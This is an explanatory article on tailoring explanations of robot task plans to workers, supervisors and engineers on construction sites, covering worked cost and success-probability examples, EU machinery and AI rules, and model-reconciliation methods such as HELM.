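# Fitting explanations of AI-generated plans to the people who work with robots on construction sites

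## Robots, plans and people on a construction site

Construction robots do building work, such as digging, laying pipes or painting, with little or no steering from a human operator. When several of them share a site with people, software called a planner can assign the jobs. The resulting plan lists the tasks, which robot or worker does each one, where and in what order, along with the expected cost and the chance of success.

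An AI-generated plan affects people who did not help make it. A plumber may find a robot in the room where she expected to work, and a site manager may have to defend a schedule produced by a long calculation. Research on how to explain the plan to each of them draws on automated planning and on human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

### Machines in use and machines in research

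*New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that for years the most successful robots on building sites were small, adaptable machines for repetitive tasks. In August, the trade magazine Contractor (2026), citing a report from the industry network BuiltWorlds, reported that contractors' use of site robots had more than doubled, though this growth rate doesn't show how many sites have any robots.

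Construction robots now include heavy machines as well as small ones. Construction Dive's *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (2026) reports that excavators are working on a number of sites with no one in the cab. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company whose founding team included former engineers from the self-driving car firm Waymo, fits excavators with sensors and computers. It tested them on active sites under human supervision for a year before removing the operator. Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, lists a water treatment plant in Nevada and a large earthwork site in Texas among the first projects. The machines clear earth, cut and fill, and dig the rough shape of foundations. Dina (2026) notes in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* that they have done this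 as paid work since August.

Companies other than Bedrock are also using autonomous machines on construction sites. In June, MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* reported an autonomous Develon excavator's first job on a live site. According to ENR, the engineering company Bechtel has used robot excavators to dig trenches on solar projects in Texas and autonomous pile-drivers elsewhere. ENR describes large, remote sites with few skilled operators nearby as good places to test such machines.

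How close people come to these machines varies. The European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes a robot excavator with eight safety measures. They include a proximity radar, alarms, status lights, physical barriers and a digital fence that confines the machine to a set area, and a trained operator can monitor and control it from a distance. Bedrock's arrangement is looser. The company told Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) that its excavators work with no physical barrier between them and the rest of the site, stop when a person or an unauthorised object gets too close, and stay still until the area clears. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, told Oitzman that the machines "operate around people" and have to react when a water truck drives up. These are the company's own statements, without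 figures for how often the machines stop or how many close calls there have been. The two arrangements call for different explanations, because a worker outside a fence mostly needs to know where the fence is, while a worker with no fence needs some idea of what the machine will do next.

Teams of robots that divide work among themselves are mostly still an ambition. Peterson described clusters of excavators, bulldozers, trucks and graders as part of Bedrock's roadmap. Boston Dynamics' *Advancing autonomous robotics for safer, more efficient construction operations* presents the software of its partner FieldAI as a foundation for coordinating whole fleets, but this is a company's description of its product and doesn't document a fleet at work. For now, a site manager sets the initial plan for a Bedrock excavator, and crews organise access, vehicle movements and nearby work.

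The research literature is at a similar stage. In *Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration*, Atibila, Kamat and Menassa (2026) sorted 214 articles from 2010 to 2025 on a scale from purely manual work to robots and people improvising together. Most of the research is near the bottom of the scale, where robots work under human supervision and adapt little by themselves. Part of the reason is that a building site changes daily and presents unforeseen obstacles, whereas a factory robot repeats a task in a controlled space. The review predates the driverless excavators of August 2026, but these would not rank much higher on a scale of collaboration because they dig alone. At the end of 2026, a planner that divides tasks among several robots and workers is therefore still a research topic.

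### What a planner takes in and gives back

A planner needs a description of the site in a fixed format that lists the robots and workers, what each can do, the tasks, the rooms, the routes between them, and the conditions that an acceptable plan must meet. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from an industrial partner. The study used this scenario only in software, without physical robots.

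The site is a multi-level office building with ten rooms, A to J. Three robots (r1, r2 and r3) and one human worker (h1) have four kinds of task to do:

- t1, foundation preparation, in rooms F and G
- t2, electrical installation, in room H
- t3, plumbing, in rooms D and E
- t4, finishing work such as painting and installing fixtures, in rooms I and J

Each move between two connected rooms costs 10 units. The plan should minimize total cost and maximize the mission's chance of success, which must be at least 95%. The table has one row for each task that a robot or worker can do.

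| Robot or worker | Starts in | Task | Cost | Chance of success | Duration | Maximum retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Room B | t1 foundation | 2 | 0.99 | 12 | 4 |
| r1 | Room B | t3 plumbing | 5 | 0.95 | 40 | 2 |
| r2 | Room C | t1 foundation | 2 | 0.98 | 13 | 4 |
| r3 | Room J | t4 finishing | 1 | 0.99 | 18 | 5 |
| h1 | Room H | t2 electrical | 8 | 0.97 | 25 | 2 |
| h1 | Room H | t3 plumbing | 10 | 0.98 | 35 | 1 |

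Costs are abstract units that stand for resources such as energy or time. The durations have no stated unit, so although r1 takes longer than the worker to do the plumbing, the difference can't be given in minutes.

There are seven jobs if each room is counted separately. Only the worker can do the wiring, and only r3 can do the finishing. Each of the two foundation jobs can go to r1 or r2, and each of the two plumbing jobs can go to r1 or the worker, so there are sixteen ways to assign the work, ignoring order and routes.

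Suppose first that nobody may retry, and that one failure does not make another more likely. The chance of mission success is then the product of the seven separate chances. The best allocation gives the foundations to r1 and the plumbing to the worker:

0.99² × 0.97 × 0.98² × 0.99² ≈ 0.895

That is under 95%, so without retries no plan for this site is acceptable. A job with success chance p and up to k retries fails only if all k + 1 attempts fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(k+1). For r1's plumbing this is 1 − 0.05³ = 0.999875, and for the worker's it is 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996. With retries, all sixteen allocations are comfortably above 95%. The robot is less likely than the worker to complete the plumbing on a single attempt, but slightly more likely to complete it overall, because it may try three times and the worker only twice.

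Before counting moves between rooms, r1 also has the lower cost. One attempt at the plumbing in both rooms costs 10 units with r1 and 20 with the worker. But each move between rooms costs 10 units, so if sending r1 to do the pipes adds two moves to the plan, using the worker costs less.

Because the plan with the lowest cost may not be the one most likely to succeed, the planner that Vázquez and colleagues used returns several plans instead of one. These plans are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan improves on them in cost or chance of success without being worse on the other. A person or a further rule still has to choose among them.

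A plan is opaque to the people it affects, even on a site this small. The worker in room H sees a robot go off to do plumbing that he could do himself, and probably do right first time. The reasons are a limit on retries and the length of a route, and he can see neither. The plan lists only the chosen assignment, so he has no alternatives to compare it with. Plans of this sort also use terms that don't help him, such as task identifiers, expected costs and Pareto optimality. Some planners also compute a new plan when a task fails or a requirement changes, so a reason that held in the morning may not hold in the afternoon.

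A planner also uses only the information in the site description. Vázquez and colleagues had three language models (AI systems that write text) translate twenty variants of the construction problem from ordinary English into the planner's format. The planner could read every file, but it found a workable plan for only four of GPT-5's twenty files and four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, compared with all twenty of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Vázquez and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete problem descriptions; in one variant, nobody on site could do the finishing work. Incomplete descriptions cannot be the whole explanation if all three models worked from the same variants. Either DeepSeek added something the descriptions lacked or the other two models lost something. In either case, a plan can follow correctly from a description that is wrong about the site.

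### The people around the machines

Whether an explanation helps depends on the person as much as on the plan. A person's mental model of a robot is what they believe about how it works and what it can do. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, base their whole account of explanation on the idea that people judge a robot's behaviour against this model, so a good plan can look like a mistake. A worker who believes that r1 can only pour foundations will think the plumbing assignment is an error until someone corrects that belief.

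Situation awareness concerns the present moment. In *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, a review of 61 experiments, Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022) divide it into perception, comprehension and projection. In the example, the worker would notice that r1 has stopped in room D, understand that an attempt at a pipe has failed, and foresee that the robot is about to try again. A worker who notices that the robot has stopped, but doesn't understand why or foresee what it will do next, may walk into the room at the wrong time.

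Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands of a person at a given moment. Too much causes stress and errors, but too little causes boredom and lapses of attention, so a robot that takes over all the easy work does not necessarily make the remaining job safer. Explanations also add to the load, and a worker who is reading a message about a robot is probably not watching it.

Overreliance means following a system when it is wrong. Hopko and colleagues found that as people come to trust a robot, they give it more tasks and supervise it less. That may be a sensible use of attention if the robot is reliable, but it becomes overreliance when the robot or the plan fails and nobody is checking.

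Oversight, a person's ability to notice a bad plan or action and correct or stop it in time, then suffers. Being a supervisor does not guarantee this ability. People who monitor a machine passively tend to lose track of what it is doing and find it hard to take over again. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of early versions of Tesla's Autopilot, whose design seemed to assume that a driver could return to full alertness the moment the system met something unforeseen. An emergency stop button on a building site has the same limitation, because a worker has to know when to press it. Poor oversight could have serious consequences in an industry that is already dangerous. In 2023, 1,075 people died at work in US construction, more than in any other sector, according to official figures that Atibila and colleagues cite.

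Most of the findings Hopko and colleagues report come from small experiments, with about 21 participants on average and a mean age of 27. Only 13 of the 61 papers stated how much experience the participants had with such robots. The concepts apply readily to a building site, but the effects may differ in size there.

### Showing a plan, explaining it and adapting the explanation

People often use "explaining a plan" for three different activities, one of which is simply showing the plan. Suppose the planner has given both plumbing jobs to r1. A screen or a sheet of paper can show that r1 will work in room D and then in room E. That may be all a worker needs to stay out of the way, and it may let a manager spot a clash with a delivery, but it gives neither of them grounds to judge whether the assignment is good.

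Explaining the plan means saying why the planner chose it over an alternative. The obvious alternative here is to use the worker, and the explanation would be that r1's attempts cost half as much, that r1 has more of them, and that the route does not cancel out the saving. Someone who knows that the door to room D is blocked this week can then object, because the explanation exposes an assumption about the route.

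Adapting the explanation means choosing what to say, and how, for a particular person. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the simplest explanation of a decision is a trace of the steps that led to it, but whether someone can follow the trace depends on what they already know. They compare this to a physician, who explains the same diagnosis one way to the patient and another way to colleagues. COMPASS, the method that Vázquez and colleagues tried out on this site, likewise keeps the plan the same and varies the detail, tone and format of the text that a language model writes about it.

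A message that r1 will be doing the pipes today can be well suited to its reader without explaining the plan. A full table of costs and probabilities may contain every reason for the plan but be useless to a worker in the middle of a job. The distinction between the plan, its explanation and the tailoring also matters in experiments. If workers who receive a tailored explanation do better than workers who receive none, the benefit may have come from the explanation, from the tailoring, or just from seeing the plan.

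## What each role on the site needs to know

An explanation of a plan helps someone if it is relevant to a decision they have to make. A designer can therefore choose its content by listing what the person could do next and keeping only the facts that would change their choice.

Suppose r1 is about to start on the pipes in room D, where a worker has left her drill. She can go in now, wait, or borrow another drill. Each attempt at the pipes costs 5 units, but her explanation can leave that out because even 50 would make no difference to her. She does need to know that r1 may stop, look finished and start again. The cost manager cares about the 5 units and hardly at all about the restart.

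The table applies the same test to six roles. The times are rough estimates and will vary between sites.

| Role | Decision | Question | Time available | What a misunderstanding can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby worker | Enter, wait or move away | Is it about to move, and where to? | Seconds | An injury |
| Robot operator | Let the robot continue, take over or stop it | Why has it stopped, and what will it try next? | Seconds to a minute | An injury or damage if a real fault goes on; lost time if the operator interrupts a normal retry |
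| Supervisor | Send a crew into a room or hold it back | When will the room be free, and what could delay that? | Minutes | An idle crew, or a crew in the robot's way |
| Safety manager | Approve the plan, change it or add barriers | Where can people and robots meet, and what stops the robot if they do? | Hours | A hazard for everyone who relies on the approval |
| Robotics engineer | Correct the site description or leave it alone | Which input or limit produced this assignment? | Hours | The same error in every later plan |
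| Cost manager | Accept the plan or pay for another | What will it cost, and what would the alternative cost? | Days | Money |

Workers near a robot are at the most risk and have the least time for an explanation. They can't take one in while the robot is moving towards them, so they need most of it beforehand. The safety manager can and should read several pages, because other people will trust a barrier without knowing why it is there.

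Two people may also need the same fact in different levels of detail. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han and Norton, 2019) describes a robot that fails to pick up an object because it cannot reach it. Its software found no set of joint angles that would bring the hand there. Han and Norton would tell an expert operator that the robot found no valid solution for inverse kinematics, the calculation of those angles, and tell a bystander only that the robot could not reach the object. The operator might reposition the robot's base, while the bystander can at most move the object closer.

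### One mission, two probabilities

Sometimes two roles need different figures for what sounds like the same question. Suppose the planner gives r1 the foundations and the plumbing, the worker h1 the electrical work and r3 the finishing. The chance that all seven jobs succeed at the first attempt is

0.99² × 0.97 × 0.95² × 0.99² ≈ 0.841

The factors are, in order, r1's two foundation jobs, the wiring, r1's two plumbing jobs and r3's two finishing jobs. With the retries that Vázquez and colleagues list for each robot and worker, the chance that the mission succeeds is

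(1 − 0.01⁵)² × (1 − 0.03³) × (1 − 0.05³)² × (1 − 0.01⁶)² ≈ 0.9997

As before, this assumes that attempts are independent and that retries do not include the first attempt. If the limit includes the first attempt, the chance of success is about 99.4%, which still meets the 95% requirement.

A manager who wants to know whether the work will get done needs the 99.97% figure. The worker beside the robot needs the 84% figure, because it means that about one mission in six includes a retry, which involves movement she may not expect. If the figures were swapped, the manager would reject a plan that meets the requirement, and the worker would conclude that unexpected movements almost never happen.

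The 84% also covers jobs she is nowhere near. For someone who works beside r1 all day, only r1's four jobs matter, and the chance that it completes them all without a retry is 0.99² × 0.95², or about 88%. For someone who is there only while r1 does the pipes in room D, the chance of a retry is 5%. She can't use even that figure on the spot, so she needs to be told that r1 may stop and start again, and that she should keep clear until it has left the room.

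The same retries affect the other roles differently. One attempt at the plumbing lasts 40 time units. If each retry takes as long as the first attempt, r1 could occupy the room for 80 or even 120. A supervisor who has booked the next crew to start after 40 needs to know that. The cost manager can almost ignore retries. Assuming each attempt costs the full amount, they add about 0.8 units on average to the 24 that the seven jobs cost if nothing fails, while a single extra move between rooms costs 10.

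The engineer and the safety manager need to know that the result assumes attempts fail independently of one another. A robot that has the wrong pipe fitting will probably fail three times in a row. If no retry ever worked, the chance of mission success would be back at 84%. It would drop to the 95% limit if retrying could not fix about three in ten first failures. The planner's figures don't include this share, so someone has to find it from the robots' past work.

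### The people around a concrete printer

On-site concrete printing brings several roles together around one machine. The printer builds walls from layers of fresh concrete, usually with a nozzle on a gantry, a large frame that travels over an open part of the site. In *A Three-Layer Taxonomy and Predictive Digital Twin for Role-Aware Human–Robot Collaboration*, Chahbaz, Chmayssany and colleagues (2026) identify five roles around the printer: the operator at a console, the rebar worker who places steel between layers, the material handler who looks after the pump, the supervisor, and the passer-by.

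Chahbaz and colleagues propose a digital twin, a software model of the site that sensors keep up to date. It would forecast where each person and the gantry will be 5 and 30 seconds ahead, and every 5 seconds it would choose one of seven responses for each person. Emergency stops would run separately and faster. They reject a single safety score for the whole site because it would hide the differences between roles. For a passer-by, about whom the system has no information, the standard response is to slow or stop the gantry depending on distance. A supervisor on an inspection gets a warning about weak parts of the structure along the route, since a section of wall printed eight minutes ago is weaker than one printed eighty minutes ago.

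The operator's problem is mental effort. Chahbaz and colleagues cite an experiment with a related method, in which a robot and workers sprayed concrete beams together. Productivity was about three times that of manual casting and workers carried less than half the weight, but the work demanded a lot of mental effort from the operator. The proposed system would therefore adjust the pace of the operator's alerts, hold back some notifications, and slow the gantry if its estimate of the operator's mental load suddenly rose.

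The rebar worker's case shows most clearly how the content of an explanation depends on the decision the worker has to make. He steps into the printing area during a scheduled pause between layers. Within 5 seconds the system identifies him as a rebar worker and switches the gantry to a hand-off mode with restricted motion. Printing resumes when he signals that he has finished or when a set time runs out. Meanwhile, the concrete in the nozzle ages, and a long delay weakens the bond between layers. If the concrete deteriorates too far, the gantry instead moves on to the end of the current strip before it stops.

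He has to decide whether to reach in and how long to stay. He needs to know that hand-off mode is on, since he may arrive a few seconds before it starts. He also needs to know that the pause can end without his signal, and that the gantry may move because of the concrete even if he has done nothing. The proposal describes in detail what the gantry should do, but includes little about what to tell him, apart from a notice that a stop is coming. The order of events is also worrying, because it isn't clear how the gantry can safely finish a strip while he is still inside.

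Chahbaz and colleagues drew the five roles from current printing projects but have not tried the seven responses on a site. They tested only the part that estimates stress, using public data recorded outside construction. Unlike the table of six roles, their list includes a material handler and leaves out the cost manager. A planner for another kind of work would need its own list of roles.

### What the rules require, and for whom

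The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, comes close to imposing a legal duty to explain a plan. Under the ergonomic requirements in Annex III, some machines must, where relevant, communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". The regulation covers construction machinery and applies from 20 January 2027, though sellers may still sell machines that were lawfully on the EU market before then.

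This duty applies only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work at varying levels of autonomy. Elsewhere the Regulation links self-evolving behaviour to machine learning, so a robot that carries out a plan computed by fixed rules might not be covered. The duty is also owed only to operators, meaning people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. It does not cover a plumber who happens to be in room D, whom the Regulation calls an exposed person, meaning someone in the danger zone.

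An exposed person has the most urgent question in the table but the weakest legal claim to an answer, because the rules provide protection but hardly any explanation. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, have sensors that detect people nearby, or both, and its maker must warn of any remaining risks. Machinery in general must also give a warning before it starts, and leave people time to get out, if the operator can't check that the danger zone is empty and the controls don't prevent a start while someone is there. For mobile machinery, however, that warning is compulsory only when it reverses.

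The Regulation requires more information for the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine, who watches it from a distance and is not necessarily the site supervisor. Where a supervisory function is relevant, it must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe position, and alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that call for intervention. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

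Under these rules, the information needed to control a machine must not overload the operator, and designers must avoid monitoring tasks that demand long concentration. Technical standards will have to make these requirements measurable. *Signed, sealed, delivered*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, notes that the official request for those standards includes cognitive workload.

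All these duties fall on the manufacturer, which may include a contractor who connects several robots to one planner. The European Union treats machines that are arranged and controlled to work as an integral whole as a single machine, and it treats someone who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. It is uncertain whether sharing a task planner makes several robots an integral whole.

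The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it properly. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Both articles are written for the company and its overseers, so they would help the supervisor or the safety manager more than the worker with the drill.

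The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026. In July the European Union postponed them and changed how they apply to machinery. Robots that count as machinery will no longer have to meet Articles 13 and 14 directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, a manufacturer should in principle then need only one conformity assessment, under machinery law.

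The new requirements will cover AI that is a machine or a safety component of one. A planner that only saves money may be neither. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that AI used only for efficiency or convenience is generally not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. A planner that could send a robot into an occupied room might fall under that exception, depending on what else would stop the robot.

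A planner can also become high-risk through how it assigns work to people. The law firm Faegre Drinker lists allocating tasks by individual behaviour or personal traits among the high-risk workplace uses. The rules for these uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and they cover systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which was open for comment until 23 July 2026, classes a system as high-risk if it divides work in a law firm using each lawyer's billing hours, speed and responsiveness. It does not class a tool that matches employees' bookings to free desks as high-risk.

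The planner in the running example could be high-risk or not, depending on where its figures come from. It gives h1 a 98% chance of completing a plumbing job at the first attempt, and the plan could look identical whatever the source of that figure. If it is a general figure for qualified plumbers, the planner resembles the desk-booking tool. If it comes from h1's own record of mistakes, the planner assigns work by individual performance and is probably high-risk.

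Two voluntary standards are also relevant. ISO 10218:2025 sets safety requirements for industrial robots and the cells in which they work. According to Chahbaz and colleagues, it was written for stationary robot arms in fixed cells. It describes four ways for robots and people to share a space: the robot stands still under monitoring, a person guides it by hand, it keeps its speed and distance within limits, or it limits its force. Site robots can use these modes, as they do in the concrete-printing proposal, but the modes cover only how a robot moves near people, not what people learn about its plan.

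IEEE 7001, published in 2022, covers transparency in autonomous systems of any kind, including site robots. It sets separate transparency levels, from 0 to 5, for groups including users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, and accident investigators. For users, level 1 is little more than accessible documentation. At level 3 a user can ask the system what it has just done and get a brief explanation, and at level 5 the explanation is continuous and adapts to the user's needs. The standard does not say which level a given robot must reach, so a site would have to choose. It also provides for some transparency to bystanders, unlike the Machinery Regulation's duty to communicate planned actions.

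### When one person has several roles

One person can have several of the roles in the table. In the running example, h1 is the electrician in room H. When he walks through room D while r1 is working there, he is a nearby worker with seconds to decide. If all three of r1's attempts at a pipe fail, which is rare, he is the only other one who can do the plumbing, and he will need to know what state r1 has left it in. On a small site, the supervisor may also be the safety manager and watch the budget. A report that the mission has a 99.97% chance of success would satisfy this person in one role but leave out what they need in another.

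A fixed role label can therefore trigger the wrong treatment. In the concrete-printing proposal, someone has to assign each worker's role by hand. A supervisor who kneels to straighten a steel bar is briefly doing a rebar worker's job and facing the same risk, but under the supervisor label the gantry would still keep moving at moderate speed. The system would record posture, which could reveal the mismatch, and Chahbaz and colleagues plan to infer roles automatically in later work. The European Union's definitions avoid part of the problem because they depend on what people are doing and where they are. An engineer who steps into the danger zone immediately becomes an exposed person, whatever her job title.

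Job titles are also a poor guide to what people know. A labourer who has spent six months beside r1 may predict its retries better than an engineer who started on Monday. COMPASS divides users into AI and robotics experts, finance and administrative staff, and non-experts, so it would put that labourer with the non-experts. Chahbaz and colleagues record experience separately from role, which is an improvement, but they don't measure how well either predicts what a person knows.

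Han and Norton point out that researchers have paid little attention to users who start as novices and gain experience. They also note that the same person may want a short reason first and a technical one a moment later. They address this by storing explanations at several levels of detail and linking them, so that someone who gets the bystander's version can ask for the operator's.

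## Fitting the content to what the person already knows

With Han and Norton's linked explanations, the listener has to ask for more detail. Planning researchers have tried a more direct approach, working out which facts the person is missing and telling them only those. The person's question is usually the best clue to what they are missing.

### Why this and not that?

Someone who asks why r1 is doing the plumbing often has an alternative in mind. Researchers call this alternative a foil, and a question that contains one a contrastive question. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation methods for robots, cites several studies in which people's questions about plans were contrastive. The answer depends on the foil. "Why is r1, and not the worker, doing the plumbing?" calls for a comparison of costs, while "Why is r1 doing the plumbing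 today and not tomorrow?" is about the order of the tasks.

Planning software can treat a foil as an extra rule. It adds the condition that the worker does the plumbing, computes the best plan that meets this condition, and compares it with the original plan. On the example site, the comparison would show the higher cost of the worker's attempts.

This shows how much worse the foil is, but not always why. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues give the example of a planner that sends one delivery truck and not another. Saying that the second truck would take a longer route describes the difference, but the reason for it is a weight limit on a bridge. Software can find such a reason by deleting conditions from the problem until the two plans are equally good.

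### Correcting only the beliefs that matter

Model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the listener's mental model, compares two descriptions of the task. One, M^R, is the description the planner used. The other, M^H, is what the person believes. The plan π is the cheapest one in M^R, but in M^H it either fails or costs more than some other plan. An explanation E is a set of corrections to M^H after which

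C(π, M^H + E) = C*(M^H + E)

Here C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π in a model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the lowest-cost plan in that model. Once the person has accepted the corrections, the robot's plan is also the best plan they can find. *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026) adds that every correction must agree with M^R and that the set of corrections should be as small as possible.

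Suppose the worker h1 has two false beliefs. He thinks that each of r1's attempts at the plumbing costs 12 units, when it costs 5, and that r3 may retry the finishing work only three times, when it may retry five. If the routes cost the same either way, he will expect to do the plumbing himself, because his own attempts cost 10 units each. Correcting the first belief is enough to make the plan the cheapest in his model too. The second belief doesn't need correcting, because only r3 can do the finishing.

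Listing every difference between the models would also work, but Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, warn that a long list can raise the listener's cognitive load and reduce their situation awareness. If the listener gets only the smallest set of corrections, those that explain a later plan can make the earlier one look wrong again. A somewhat larger set can prevent this.

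Finding the smallest set of corrections is also very hard. Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, proved that the standard version of the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. To check even one candidate set, the software has to show that no better plan exists in the corrected model. According to Sreedharan and Bercher, most implementations still search blindly through the possible sets.

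A robot can sometimes avoid the explanation by following the plan that the person expects, provided that it can carry that plan out. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, have the planner minimise

|E| + α × (C(π, M^R) − C*(M^R))

where |E| is the number of corrections and α is the weight given to each extra unit of cost. The 2018 study, set in a simulated search and rescue mission, shows what the choice can involve. The robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one, and plans that matched the person's map cost 16 and needed none. Nearly tripling the cost of a job to save two or three sentences would rarely make sense on a building site, though a worker right beside the machine may be safer if it moves as he expects.

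### One detour, two missing facts

Model reconciliation requires M^H, but nobody on a site will write down everything an electrician believes about r1. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) replace the single known model with a family of possible ones. Their method, HELM, assumes that the person has the same picture of the task as the planner, but with some facts missing.

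Suppose that r1 has finished work in room F with its battery at 40%, and that it will fit the pipes in room D next. F and D are connected, but the plan sends r1 from F to a charger in room B, back to F and then on to D. That is three moves, or 30 units, where one would seem to be enough. A listener may lack any of these facts:

- **Battery:** r1 needs a charge of at least 60% to start on the pipes.
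- **Slab:** the floor of room G, which has the only other charger, is still curing, and no machine may enter.
- **Corridor:** the corridor that leads directly from B to D is closed.

Each fact can be known or unknown, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible models. HELM arranges them in a lattice, a diagram in which each line connects two models that differ by one fact. The full model is at the bottom. The levels above it hold the three models that lack one fact, then the three that lack two, and finally the one that lacks all three. To remove a fact, the software deletes it from the starting state, the goal, and the conditions and effects of every action. A model with fewer facts has fewer restrictions, so every plan that works in reality also works in the simplified models, but some impossible plans seem to work there too.

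The electrician asks why r1 doesn't go straight from F to D. He must believe this would work, so he can't know the battery fact, which leaves four of the eight models of what he knows. The software doesn't need to determine whether he knows about the slab or the corridor. Adding facts to a model can only rule plans out, so a fact that rules out the direct route in the model with none of these facts also rules it out in the other three models.

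The software therefore tests each fact by adding it to the model that contains the fewest facts. Adding the slab fact makes no difference, because the foil never enters G. Adding the corridor fact makes no difference either. Adding the battery fact shows that the foil would fail, so the software tells the electrician that r1 needs 60% charge to start on the pipes and has only 40%.

The robotics engineer questions the same detour, but she already knows about the battery. Room G is next to both F and D, so she asks why r1 doesn't charge in G and continue to D, which would take two moves. The battery doesn't explain why r1 can't do this, because it would arrive charged. Only the floor slab rules out her route, so she needs to hear that it is still curing, which the electrician doesn't need to be told.

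This example is modelled on one in *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021), a longer version of the HELM paper. In that example, a Mars rover returns to base to recharge before it samples a rock. An observer who expected it to go straight to the rock learns about the battery threshold, and an engineer who suggested solar charging learns that the panels are not active.

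The answer depends on the question, not on the person's job title. An electrician who asked about the charger in G would be told about the slab. But the question gives only limited evidence of what the person knows. The engineer's foil proves that she doesn't know about the slab, but it doesn't prove that she knows about the battery, because her route also works in a model where charging is merely pointless. A colleague would immediately guess from her question that she knows about the battery, but the basic method doesn't use that clue.

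HELM can also account for how technical a fact is. In a demonstration, a robot asked a person to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. Someone who asked why the robot didn't do it itself was told that the shelf was out of reach, but an expert who suggested a lower grip was told that the gripper would hit the table. The 2021 version lets a designer penalize more technical facts so that the software tries simpler ones first.

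### Several questions at once

Several people may need answers from the same morning briefing. For example, a pipefitter might want robot r1 to cut through G and do the pipes in E before D, while the supervisor wants it to charge in B and take the corridor.

| Who asks | Foil | Facts that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Electrician | Go straight from F to D | Battery |
| Engineer | Charge in G, then go to D | Slab |
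| Pipefitter | Go through G to E without charging | Battery or slab |
| Supervisor | Charge in B, then take the corridor to D | Corridor |

If only the pipefitter is asking, mentioning either the battery or the slab would be enough. If the engineer is also at the briefing, mentioning the slab is enough for both of them, and adding the battery would only make the explanation longer. The best fact to give one person can therefore depend on who else is asking.

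A fact rules out a foil by adding a condition that the foil does not meet. If two facts each fail to rule out a foil, they also fail together. Ruling out one foil therefore never takes more than one fact, and the software can find the one that is easiest to explain by trying each fact in turn.

The task becomes difficult when there are several foils, because it is then a version of set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest lists that together contain every item. The items are foils, and each fact corresponds to the list of foils it defeats. Sreedharan and colleagues show that any set cover problem can be written in this form. Checking a proposed set of facts is also quick, so deciding whether k facts are enough is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. The number of combinations to try grows from eight with three facts to more than a billion with thirty.

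A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the fact that requires the fewest changes to the listener's model per unanswered foil. According to the paper, the result requires at most ln k times the minimum number of changes, where k is the largest number of foils that one fact answers. That can't be quite right, because for k = 1 it gives zero changes. The standard bound for set cover is a factor of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or about 2.1 for k = 4.

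The shortcut did much better than this in tests on five standard planning domains with 30 problems each. With four foils, its explanations were between 1% and 7% worse than the best possible ones. In the rover domain it took 49 seconds on average, compared with 204 for a blind search. Explanations were also short, with one foil in that domain taking fewer than 4 changes to the listener's model, compared with about 169 for telling the listener everything. The listeners were simulated, though, and their foils came from randomly chosen models in the lattice.

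The rule of one fact per foil applies only to foils that can't work. Leaving the plumbing to the worker is a foil that would work but might cost more than the plan. If a foil's cost looks 15 units lower than the plan's, and two missing facts each add 10 units to it, the worker needs both facts to see that the plan costs less. Sreedharan and colleagues extended the search to such cases in 2021, but the greedy shortcut does not apply there.

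### How people explain plans, and what helps them

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two experiments with the search and rescue task. In the first, students saw a robot's route on an accurate map and had to justify it to a teammate whose map showed the rubble in the wrong places. Each student explained 12 plans. The 12 students with no length limit mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10, who had to use as little information as possible, mostly marked the smallest set of differences that made the route look best.

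Both groups had instructions to explain the plan by correcting the teammate's map. The experiment can therefore show how much people choose to correct, but not whether they would have explained the plan this way without being told to. Many participants also wrote comments, some of which compared the cost of the route with that of an alternative route.

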